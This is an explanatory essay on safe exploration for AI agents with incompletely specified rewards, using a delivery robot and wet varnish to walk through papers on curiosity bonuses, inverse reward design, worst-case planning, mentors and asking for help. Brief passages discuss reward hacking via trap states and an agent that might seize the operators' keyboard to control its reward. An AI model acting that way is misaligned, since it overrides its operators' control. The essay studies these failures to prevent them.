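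Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, give agents a small penalty whenever an observation repeats an earlier one. They don't reward novelty, because they expect that to pull agents away from the task. In a simulated household described in text, the penalty cut repeated observations from 59% to 37% of steps and raised the share of episodes in which agents found the object they were looking for from 76.6% to 87.5%. This is good evidence that exploration helps an agent that already has the right goal. The penalized agents also visited more places per episode, 6.2 compared with 4.7, but the task reward did not depend on whether the owner would have minded them looking there.

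Punjwani and Goldblum's remedy is to train a separate "explorer" model with the bonus, keep only its correct and well-formed solutions, and teach those to a "student" model that never receives the bonus. A single round raised the smallest model's accuracy to 48.9% with the same number of training updates. This works because a program can throw out the explorer's bad answers, but no such program exists for checking answers against the designer's unstated wishes.

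An agent may also find something useful and not use it. In one experiment in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), the researchers placed a solution where agents would find it. The model gpt-oss-120b found the solution's documentation in 97.54% of runs but used the solution in 0.53%. Such an agent could read a note about fresh varnish on a floor and still drive across it.

### The alarm environment

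Some curiosity objectives reward real learning about the environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) introduces a machine to separate them from the others. The machine has an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. In play mode, the display stays on, showing digits that respond to the agent's buttons and colors that follow a coin toss. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

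Inspection is a better experiment than watching the display. An agent that inspects can toss its own coins to reproduce anything the display would have shown, because it already knows the rule behind the display. Without inspecting, it can't recover the answer, because the alarm may still ring later no matter how long it has been silent.

Viteri and colleagues worked out which choice maximizes each objective:

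| Objective | What earns reward | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Observations the agent has seldom seen | Play |
| Surprise | Observations the agent thought improbable | Play |
| Empowerment | Influence over a later observation | Play |
| Information gain | Change in beliefs, in bits | Inspection |
| Brier gain | Squared change in beliefs | Inspection |

The count result holds if the agent adds up its rewards over at least 64 steps. The results for surprise and empowerment hold however much the agent discounts later rewards. Each coin toss on the display gives one bit of surprise, so an agent that keeps playing earns reward indefinitely. An agent that inspects can expect only 3 bits of surprise in its whole life, 2 at startup and 1 from the alarm, given the beliefs that Viteri and colleagues assign it.

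The two belief-based objectives also have limits. If the agent sums its rewards forever without discounting later ones, every policy earns the same total information gain, 2 bits. As the silence continues, an agent that skipped inspection becomes steadily more confident that the alarm will never ring, so it collects the same total more slowly. This tie requires infinitely many possible delays. If there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability, any policy that is strictly better at exploring also earns strictly more total information gain and Brier gain.

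A reward for changing beliefs can also fail if it uses the wrong measure of change. Suppose there are four unknown bits, and so 16 equally likely possibilities. One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals only three, one at a time. The first gains 4 bits of information and the second gains 3. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the agent gets 1.875 for the first action and 3 for the second, 1 for each bit. The second action gets more reward, even though it reveals less, because it reveals the bits in separate steps.

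These results apply to policies that maximize each objective exactly. They don't show how often a trained agent would go wrong, and the machine was built to expose such failures.

### Being curious about intent

Even information gain rewards learning about how the environment works. The obvious fix is to include the intended reward among the things the agent wants to learn. The total information in a history then splits into two parts:

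$$I(T, r^*; h_n) = I(T; h_n) + I(r^*; h_n \mid T)$$

The first part is what the history tells the agent about the dynamics, and the second is what it adds about the designer's intent once the agent knows the dynamics. If the agent observes only transitions, the second part is zero, so adding intent to its curiosity objective doesn't change how it explores.

The agent can learn about the intended reward if it can observe something that depends on that reward, such as an answer from the designer. When varnish and flooring are equally likely, an honest answer gives the robot one bit of information about the reward. Its first crossing gives 0.28 bits, all about grip. A robot that maximizes information gain about both the reward and grip would therefore ask before crossing.

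The robot would also ask about things that don't matter. If the designer is equally likely to want any of eight dishes for lunch, the answer provides 3 bits of information, so the robot would ask about lunch before it asked about the floor. Ranking the questions by value of information puts the floor first, because knowing whether the surface is varnish improves the robot's expected result from −10 to −7 per delivery, while knowing about lunch doesn't improve it.

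### Exploring in the service of a goal

Ideally, an agent explores because the information helps it achieve its goal. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that this makes exploration one-sided, because the agent seeks information that helps with its current goal but has no reason to seek information that would show the goal to be wrong.

Hubinger describes an agent that has learned to look for a green arrow in mazes, when its designers wanted it to reach the end. Exploring a larger maze makes the agent better at finding its way around, but it won't try both the arrow and the end to discover which one the designers meant. Exploration makes the agent more capable without correcting its goal, and Hubinger considers this the most worrying combination.

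Rohin Shah replied that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore that too, and could use the value of information to do so, just as it does when exploring the environment. This requires a well-specified distribution over possible objectives, but exploring an environment also requires some prior expectation about what an action might reveal. Shah added that people can sometimes supply the information directly, so the agent doesn't have to explore for it.

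Hubinger agreed in principle, but he was unsure how to build an agent that values information about its own objective, how to verify that someone had built one, and where the right distribution would come from.

In the delivery robot example, the value of the designer's answer depends heavily on that distribution. If the robot gives varnish a probability of 1/2, the answer is worth 3 per delivery. If it gives varnish 1%, it expects −4.2 from the short route and −4.06 with the answer, so the answer is worth only 0.14. If it gives varnish no probability at all, the answer is worth nothing and the robot will never give up any reward to ask. Shah's reply is therefore correct for an agent whose uncertainty is reasonable, while Hubinger's argument applies in full to an agent that is certain of the wrong goal. Inverse reward design is one proposed way to get the distribution, though it still needs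 a prior.

The agent also couldn't learn which goal the designers meant just by trying both the arrow and the end of the maze. It would need to observe something that depended on what they meant, such as the reaction of a designer who was watching.

Shah also pointed out, and Hubinger agreed, that a human-designed algorithm, such as random network distillation, often does the exploring during training, and the agent itself doesn't decide what to learn. So Hubinger's argument fits best when the trained agent chooses what to investigate during a task.

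### Agents that try everything

Exploration carries another danger, even if the agent sees the true reward at every step. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents. With probability 1, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in any environment that a computer program could describe. The environment may contain traps, and it never resets.

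The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven: the agent never gets close to receiving maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that the agent no longer gets repeated, recognizable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The paper's title comes from applying this result to the agent's own destruction.

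The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose it gave up on some plan after $n$ attempts, although it still had opportunities to try it. There is a possible environment that behaves exactly like the real one until attempt $n+1$, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent's history fits both environments equally well, so it would give up in the second one too, miss the maximal reward, and never become optimal there. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment.

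If each attempt causes an event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that chance is below 1% after 500 attempts. If the event is the delivery robot driving over wet varnish, an agent with this guarantee will eventually do it unless the opportunities stop.

A sophisticated curiosity objective does not avoid this. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about its environment. Inq's probability of exploring falls to zero because its initial uncertainty is finite, but a probability can fall slowly enough that the agent still explores infinitely often, as it would with a probability of $1/t$ at step $t$. Inq is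 strongly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem applies to it.

The theorem doesn't specify when an event will happen, so it may matter little for a robot with a short working life. An event can also become inaccessible for harmless reasons, such as the varnish drying. And if the agent can recover from every mistake, as much of reinforcement learning theory assumes, it loses only time by trying everything. The result also doesn't cover agents without the guarantee, and nobody has shown that a practical robot or language model has it. The guarantee is less attractive than it sounds, since an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no other policy could do better from there.

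An agent that weighs the value of information may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 1/2. A second button may give a reward of 1 from the start, may begin doing so at some unknown later step, or may never give a reward. At the start, trying the second button once has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has fallen to about 1%, and another attempt has an expected value below 0.46. The agent is better off leaving the button alone, even though it will never know whether it was right. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and for agents that need to keep learning, they propose leaving the exploratory actions to a mentor.

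## Restrict exploration where the reward is unspecified

If visiting a state won't show an agent what the designer wants there, the agent needs another way to decide whether to enter. It first has to identify the states where the reward is unspecified. It can then weigh the risk itself or leave the decision to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can tell it what to do in a given state.

### Finding the states where candidates disagree

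Designers can't list everything they forgot, but an agent that uses inverse reward design can make an approximate list from its posterior over possible intended rewards. It draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior, scores a state with each one, and marks the state as unspecified if the scores differ by enough to change what it should do.

For the delivery robot, about 95% of the sampled reward functions treat the carpet from the test building as harmless, because the designer's choice of written reward gave evidence about carpet. For the unfamiliar surface, about half of the sampled functions subtract 20 for a crossing and the rest subtract nothing.

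The robot needs more samples when harm is less likely. With a 50% chance of varnish, ten samples all agree once in 512 attempts on average. With a 10% chance, ten samples miss the varnish 35% of the time, and the robot needs 44 samples to bring that below 1%.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the approach in a gridworld called Lavaland, which has four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The designer wants a robot to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. But she writes the reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, without thinking of lava. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a literal agent, which maximizes the written reward, with a cautious one, which samples rewards the designer might have intended and plans for the worst of them. They measured how often each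 agent entered a lava cell.

In the easiest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. The weight on lava made no difference in training, so the sampled rewards gave lava different weights and the cautious agent went around it. The literal agent entered lava substantially more often.

Another version gives the robot two sensors that always agree in training. On the test maps, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A literal agent may head for the lava, depending on which sensor the written reward uses. The cautious agent has no evidence about which sensor to trust, so it goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

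Real robots rarely have an indicator for whatever their designer forgot, so the researchers also ran a version without indicators. Each cell now produced 50 noisy measurements, whose pattern depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When she fitted a linear function of the raw measurements to 1,000 examples, the results were much like those of the easiest version, and the cautious agent avoided lava even without an indicator for it.

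When she instead trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and attached the rewards to those classes, every method did much worse. The classifier had to assign lava to one of the three classes, and there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava cell a target. Inverse reward design was also harder in this setup, because it had to find a linear function of the measurements that reproduced behavior planned on the classes and estimate how uncertain that function was.

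This result is worrying for anyone who plans to use the method, because many robots sort what they see into a fixed set of categories before they score it.

### Concerns that no candidate can express

The agent can detect an unspecified state only if its candidate rewards differ in the value they assign to that state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a Lavaland robot that records terrain only as red, green and blue values, and probably no weighted sum of those values comes close to what the designer wants.

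Suppose the delivery robot records only how bright a floor is, and fresh varnish is exactly as bright as the polished stone in the test building. Every reward function based on brightness then gives the two floors the same score. If the tests showed that stone is harmless, varnish will also count as harmless under every sampled reward function, however many are drawn, and the robot will cross it as confidently as it crosses stone.

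Learned reward functions have a similar problem. *GIFT*, a 2026 paper on adapting robots to new situations, gives the example of a reward function trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush, which may assign an arbitrary value to a state that contains molding clay, even if the two objects play the same role in the task. The paper proposes to carry the reward over by inferring the person's high-level intent, so that the robot doesn't have to treat every new object as a threat. That works if the inferred intent covers what matters about the new object. For example, an agent that infers only that floors are for driving on would still ruin the varnish.

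A neural network that estimates its own uncertainty also needs training on the states where the agent will use those estimates. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) infers a distribution over reward functions from an expert's demonstrations. Its network learns to estimate uncertainty only on the states it receives in training, so the paper recommends adding states that the expert never visited, for example from the agent's own attempts. Without them, the estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the agent needs them.

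A designer can check for these failures by deliberately leaving a known hazard out of the training environment. If the samples don't disagree about that hazard, they probably won't disagree about one the designer forgot.

### Planning with the average

Once the robot has marked a state, the simplest rule is still to plan with the average of the candidates. This rule kept the robot on the long route when the probability of varnish was 1/2. At 10%, the short route is worth −4 − 0.1 × 20 = −6 and the long route is worth −10, so the robot crosses the surface. It would cross at any probability below 30%. If the surface is varnish, the robot damages it on every delivery.

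The robot can be more careful by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each route's mean, which is the optimism bonus with its sign reversed. At a 10% chance of varnish, the short route has a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 6. Subtracting half a standard deviation gives −9 and the robot still crosses, but subtracting a full one gives −12 and it goes around.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by one plus a weighted measure of uncertainty, instead of subtracting from it. The measure combines disagreement among value estimates with disagreement among simulated human annotators. Singha tested the method in a 10-by-10 grid with three trap states that gave a deceptively high reward. Over the last 100 episodes of training, a standard learner visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average,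 compared with 274 for the new method. The average observed reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Some of that fall was intended, since avoiding the traps meant forgoing their reward. But the goal gave a reward of 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent often missed the goal as well.

The delivery robot couldn't use this rule as it stands, because the discount makes the uncertain route look better. Dividing by one plus the standard deviation raises the short route's score from −6 to −0.86, while the long route, which has no uncertainty, stays at −10. Even at a 50% chance of varnish, the discount raises the short route's score from −14 to −1.3, so the robot crosses. Singha shows that the discount lowers an action's score as uncertainty grows only when the action's estimated value is positive, so a designer would first have to shift the robot's scores above zero. The choice of zero therefore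 matters a great deal, both for this rule and for worst-case planning.

### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and scores each route by its lowest value among the sampled rewards. The short route scores −24 and the long route scores −10, so the robot takes the long route whether varnish has a probability of 50% or 10%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish two ways of taking the worst case. Given sampled rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the agent can look for the single sample that is worst for the whole trajectory $\xi$,

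$$\max_{\xi}\; \min_i\; \sum_{s \in \xi} r_i(s)$$

or it can pick the worst sample separately at each step,

$$\max_{\xi}\; \sum_{s \in \xi}\; \min_i\; r_i(s)$$

Suppose a 4-step route crosses two unfamiliar surfaces. In one sample only the first surface is varnish, and in another only the second is. Either sample gives −24 for the whole trajectory, because each contains only one varnished surface. If the agent instead takes the worst case at each step, it counts a penalty of 20 on both surfaces and gets −44, a total that neither sample would give. If the way around takes 30 steps, for a total of −30, the agent crosses under the trajectory rule but goes around under the step rule.

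The step rule is more pessimistic than any of the agent's beliefs, yet it proved substantially more robust in Lavaland. The researchers suspect this is because they used a limited number of samples. Suppose a route crosses ten surfaces, each with an independent 50% chance of being varnish, and the agent draws ten samples. The step rule captures the worst case for the route if each surface is varnish in at least one sample, which has about a 99% chance. The trajectory rule captures it only if all ten are varnish in the same sample, which has about a 1% chance.

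### Why the worst case needs a reference point

A reward function represents preferences between outcomes, and adding the same constant to every outcome's reward doesn't change those preferences. Such a constant doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximizes expected reward, but it can reverse the decision of a worst-case planner.

If we add 30 to every trip under the candidate reward that treats the surface as varnish, the short route scores 6 and the long one 20, so the long route still scores 14 higher. Under the other candidate, the short route still scores −4 and the long one −10. The worst case is now −4 for the short route and −10 for the long one, so the robot drives across the floor, even though the routes' ranking under each candidate is unchanged.

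To prevent this, the agent has to measure each candidate's scores from a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- **The initial state.** Every candidate gives it a value of zero, so a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is.
- **Average behavior in training.** An uncertain agent tries to reproduce the mix of terrain it would have met there.
- **The other available trajectories.** The agent looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

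The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of path. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

The choice of reference option can matter more than the probabilities. If the delivery robot scores routes relative to the long route, the short route scores +6 or −14, and the robot takes the long route to avoid the worst case. If it scores them relative to the short route, the long route scores −6 or +14, and the robot takes the short route for the same reason. When there are only two options and the candidates disagree about which is better, the robot always chooses the reference option. A designer should therefore pick a reference already known to be acceptable.

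Another approach compares each policy with the best one under the same candidate. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The short route falls short by 14 if the surface is varnish, and the long route by 6 if it is ordinary flooring, so the robot takes the long route. If the damage were 8 instead of 20, the short route's largest shortfall would be only 2, and the robot would take the short one. A worst-case planner would still take the long route, because its worst outcome is −10 rather than −12, even though this avoids a loss of only 2 on varnish and adds six steps on ordinary flooring.

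Minimax regret removes the problem with constants but is still sensitive to scale. Multiplying one candidate's rewards by ten also multiplies its regrets by ten, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out. That paper proposes measuring the proportion of attainable value that a policy loses. But if a robot has only two routes, and each is the worst available under one of the candidates, then each loses 100% of the attainable value under that candidate and the routes tie. Rescaling has removed the information that ruining a floor is worse than driving six extra steps.

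Some comparisons need an absolute standard of harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a baseline value, which is what the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that falls short of the optimum may still be useful, but one that does worse than the baseline has caused harm. The paper also defines an orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of everything in the environment. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline toward the orthogonal value.

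Suppose that without the robot, someone would have to carry the parcel, an outcome worth −15. The long route at −10 is then an improvement, and crossing varnish at −24 is harmful. If a randomly rearranged building would be worth −10,000, ruining the floor is less than 0.1% as bad, measured from −15. A designer might accept a small chance of damage like a ruined floor to get faster deliveries, and keep strict worst-case planning for actions that could lead to something like the rearranged building.

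### What caution costs

A worst-case planner can't distinguish a forgotten hazard from a forgotten benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if the gold was missing from the training map. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to fix this.

Suppose the delivery robot comes across ten unfamiliar surfaces, nine ordinary and one varnished, each with the same pair of routes. If it goes around all ten, it wastes 54 steps on the ordinary ones and avoids a loss of 14 on the varnished one, so it ends up 40 worse off than if it had crossed them all. Going around is worthwhile only if the possible damage is greater than the robot's figures indicate, or if nobody trusts the 10% estimate.

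In a building where everything is new, a robot may have no familiar route to take. If it measures from its initial state, it would then tend to stay put, which is safe but leaves the parcels undelivered.

### A pessimist with a mentor

A mentor gives a cautious agent a way into unfamiliar states. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with a mentor who can act on the agent's behalf. Their agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far. At every step it does the following:

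1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fixed number $\beta$, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value among the models it kept.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor would beat the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

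The number $\beta$ tells the agent which possibilities to ignore. With a 10% chance of varnish and $\beta = 0.8$, ordinary flooring alone covers 90% of the robot's beliefs, so it drops the varnish model and crosses. With $\beta = 0.95$ it keeps both models and plans to go around, at −10. If it then happens to draw the flooring model, it calculates that a mentor who used the short route would get −4, so it may ask. If it draws the varnish model, it expects the mentor to go around as well and has nothing to gain by asking. (In the paper rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the robot's scores would need rescaling.)

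Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

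Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ within a certain limit on computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability the agent gives to the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which the reward is zero forever, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of this second model divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, both models fit the history equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the second model among its worst cases and expects no reward from any plan that causes $E$, so it picks another plan or defers to the mentor. The earlier proof about agents that try everything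 used a similar construction, but with an imaginary world in which an untried plan leads to maximal reward forever.

The theorem is unusually well suited to unspecified states because the designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even know it is possible. If nobody has driven over wet varnish in the building, a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably won't be the first to do so, whatever its written reward contains.

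The guarantee can require a $\beta$ very close to 1, though. Suppose the agent initially gives the true model a probability of 1%, and the model with the hell in it a thousandth of that. To get a 99% guarantee, the designer needs $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first helps, because the agent then starts with more confidence in the true model. The true model also has to be on the agent's list, and computing the posterior is intractable for any rich list of models. The performance results hold in the limit and don't specify how long the agent takes to get there.

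The theory also assumes that the agent observes rewards, and its guarantee that the agent will match the mentor applies to those rewards. If they come from a written reward function, the agent will match the mentor's *written* reward. The guarantee about new events doesn't depend on what the rewards mean, but it stops covering an event once the mentor has caused it, even if the mentor did so absent-mindedly, for example by sending the robot across the varnish.

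Cohen and Hutter also informally discuss an agent that is unsure whether its reward is the number an operator types at a keyboard or how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would refrain, because seizing the keyboard would make the operators unhappy, and their satisfaction might be its reward. They present this as a plausible motivation for pessimism and ask for more rigor before anyone relies on it.

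### When an agent can stop asking

Asking for help before every unfamiliar step would be safe but tiresome, so it matters whether an agent can learn enough to stop asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this without Bayesian inference. At each of $T$ steps, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

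The agent never sees a payoff and learns only from the mentor's choices. The same algorithm works for every payoff function that meets the paper's assumptions, so an agent can use it without knowing the intended reward.

Without an assumption relating different inputs, the agent would learn from an answer only what to do in that exact situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the mentor recommends an action for input $x'$, then taking that action at a similar input $x$ is worse than what the mentor would do at $x$ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

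Even so, their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as $T$ grows. In the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. The agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections, and there it can only guess between two actions. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of getting through all million steps is therefore about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is certain to get through.

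Mentors in practice don't follow a different rule in every part of a building, so the second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in standard theory. For example, the policy might be "cross unless the floor is glossier than some threshold". The agent then has to learn only the threshold, which it can do if the glossiness of the floors it meets is reasonably spread out. The paper's algorithm follows an ordinary learning method most of the time. Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action for a similar input, and asks the mentor if not.

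For inputs described by $n$ numbers, the total regret then shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. As $T$ grows, the share of steps spent asking therefore goes to zero, and so does the overall chance of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor are evaluated on the same sequence of inputs, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. A robot also has to collect reward, and a bad action may leave it in a state it can't escape. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to this case.

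They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so an agent without help has to guess. An agent stuck in a trap can still satisfy the guarantee for agents that try everything. Regret here, however, compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point, so choosing the wrong action leads to nearly the maximum regret.

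Under the same kind of learnability assumption, and with local generalization applied to the dynamics, they prove that regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the rate of asking both fall to zero. The proof builds on the earlier result. If an algorithm's total regret for avoiding catastrophe shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, its regret for reward is at most about $T$ times as large, which gives the exponent above. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment with infinitely many states and no resets.

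The rate is slow when it takes many numbers to describe a state. If we ignore constants and other factors, an agent with a million steps asks the mentor on about 3% of them when one number describes a state, 10% when two do, and 53% when ten do, so the mentor would have to remain available.

This approach also depends on a good measure of similarity between states. In the paper's example, two spots on an X-ray measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure would have to treat them as far apart. The agent doesn't need to know how to construct such a measure, but it does need to recognize unfamiliar states without error, and doing so reliably is still a major open problem.

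The delivery robot has the brightness problem here too. If varnish and polished stone look alike to its sensors, the robot will treat the varnish as familiar and cross it without asking, because the mentor drove across the stone. All these results compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't guarantee that the robot will judge floors better than the mentor does.

### Why safety constraints don't settle the matter

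Many methods for safe exploration use constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximizes its reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. According to Plaut and colleagues, some of these methods assume the agent knows the exact constraint in advance. Others let the agent learn the constraint, but assume that it starts with a policy known to be safe, periodically returns to its starting state, and observes the safety costs.

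These assumptions make sense when the designer knows what counts as harm and the agent needs to find out which actions cause it. But if the designer left a state out of the reward, they may have left it out of the constraint for the same reason. If a robot's safety cost covers only collisions and stairs, the robot incurs zero cost when it crosses the varnish. Crossing the varnish therefore satisfies the constraint, and an algorithm that satisfied the constraint more reliably would not prevent it.

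Singha makes the same point about constrained policy optimization, a standard method that assumes the constraints are correctly specified. In the grid with three traps, this method visited the traps 4,301 times, about as often as the learner with no constraints.

A broad constraint such as "don't damage any floor" helps if the robot can detect damage, because it can then learn by experiment, as in the earlier example of wheel marks. Many of these methods also require a known safe policy, which can serve as the reference point for worst-case planning.

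### Matching the rule to the situation

The best rule depends on what the designer can arrange. If people can repair any damage at a known cost, planning with the average is usually reasonable. But the robot can't learn from a repair that it was wrong to cross the floor, so it will repeat the mistake until someone intervenes.

A simulator lets the agent learn the dynamics without touching a real floor, and it can show which unspecified states a planned route would cross. But somebody still had to write the simulator's reward, and a surface nobody thought of will probably be missing from the simulation too. Plaut and colleagues argue that training in a controlled laboratory isn't enough for a general agent because it will eventually meet something new.

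| Can people undo the damage? | Mentor available? | Simulator available? | Rule for unspecified states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Plan with the average, and have the mentor judge the first visit to each state |
| Yes | No | Either | Plan with the average, counting repairs as a cost, and give no bonus for entering |
| No | Yes | Yes | Learn the dynamics in simulation, list the unspecified states on the planned route, and ask about them before setting out |
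| No | Yes | No | Stop and ask before entering, and use worst-case planning while waiting for an answer |
| No | No | Yes | Explore only in simulation, and outside it use worst-case planning measured from a known safe policy |
| No | No | No | Keep to the known safe policy, and leave the task undone if that policy can't complete it |

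## Ask or observe the designer instead of visiting

A cautious rule keeps the robot off the varnish, but it may also keep the robot off harmless floors for as long as it works in the building. To do better, the robot has to learn what the designer wants. It can do this with a query, which is a request for a label or other guidance. A query usually takes up the designer's time and may delay the delivery.

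### When a question is worth its cost

A correct answer is worth 3 per delivery to the robot when varnish and ordinary flooring are equally likely. More generally, if the probability of varnish is $p$, it is worth

$$\text{value}(p) = \begin{cases} 14\,p & \text{if } p \le 0.3 \\ 6\,(1-p) & \text{if } p \ge 0.3 \end{cases}$$

Below 0.3 the robot would cross without asking, so the answer helps only if the surface is varnish, when it saves 14. Above 0.3 the robot would go around, so the answer helps only if the surface is ordinary flooring, when it saves six steps. Suppose a question costs 2, as much as two extra steps:

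| Probability of varnish | Value of a correct answer, per delivery | Deliveries needed to repay the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 15 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 4 |

The answer is most valuable at 30%, where the two routes look equally good, even though the robot is most uncertain about the floor at 50%.

Designers also make mistakes. A wrong answer sends the robot around ordinary flooring, which loses 6, or across varnish, which loses 14. If the two are equally likely, a wrong answer loses 10 on average. With 5% of answers wrong, an answer is therefore worth 2.5 per delivery instead of 3, and asking is still worthwhile on the first trip. If 30% of answers were wrong, an answer would be worth nothing, and the robot should take the long route whatever the designer replied.

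### Paying to see rewards

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that faces this decision at every step. It chooses an action and whether to observe the resulting reward, which it receives either way. It tries to maximize its total reward, including the rewards it didn't observe, minus a fixed amount $c$ for each one it did. This resembles the corridor with the button, except that the agent can push the button anywhere.

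The simplest version has no states, and the agent chooses among the same several options for a known number of rounds. The best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile in one round, it won't be worthwhile in the next, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have less time left to use an answer.

It is hard to work out when to stop. An agent that considers only the next query tends to stop too early, because one more observation seldom changes which option looks best. Suppose the delivery robot gives varnish a probability of 10%, and the designer, working from a blurry photo, is wrong 25% of the time. If the first answer is "varnish", the probability rises only to 25% and the robot would still cross, so a single question is worth nothing. But if a second person independently gives the same answer, the probability rises to 50% and the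 robot should go around. Together, the two questions are worth 0.45 per delivery.

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that looks further ahead. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change which option it ranks best. It keeps querying only while those queries would cost less than a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost.

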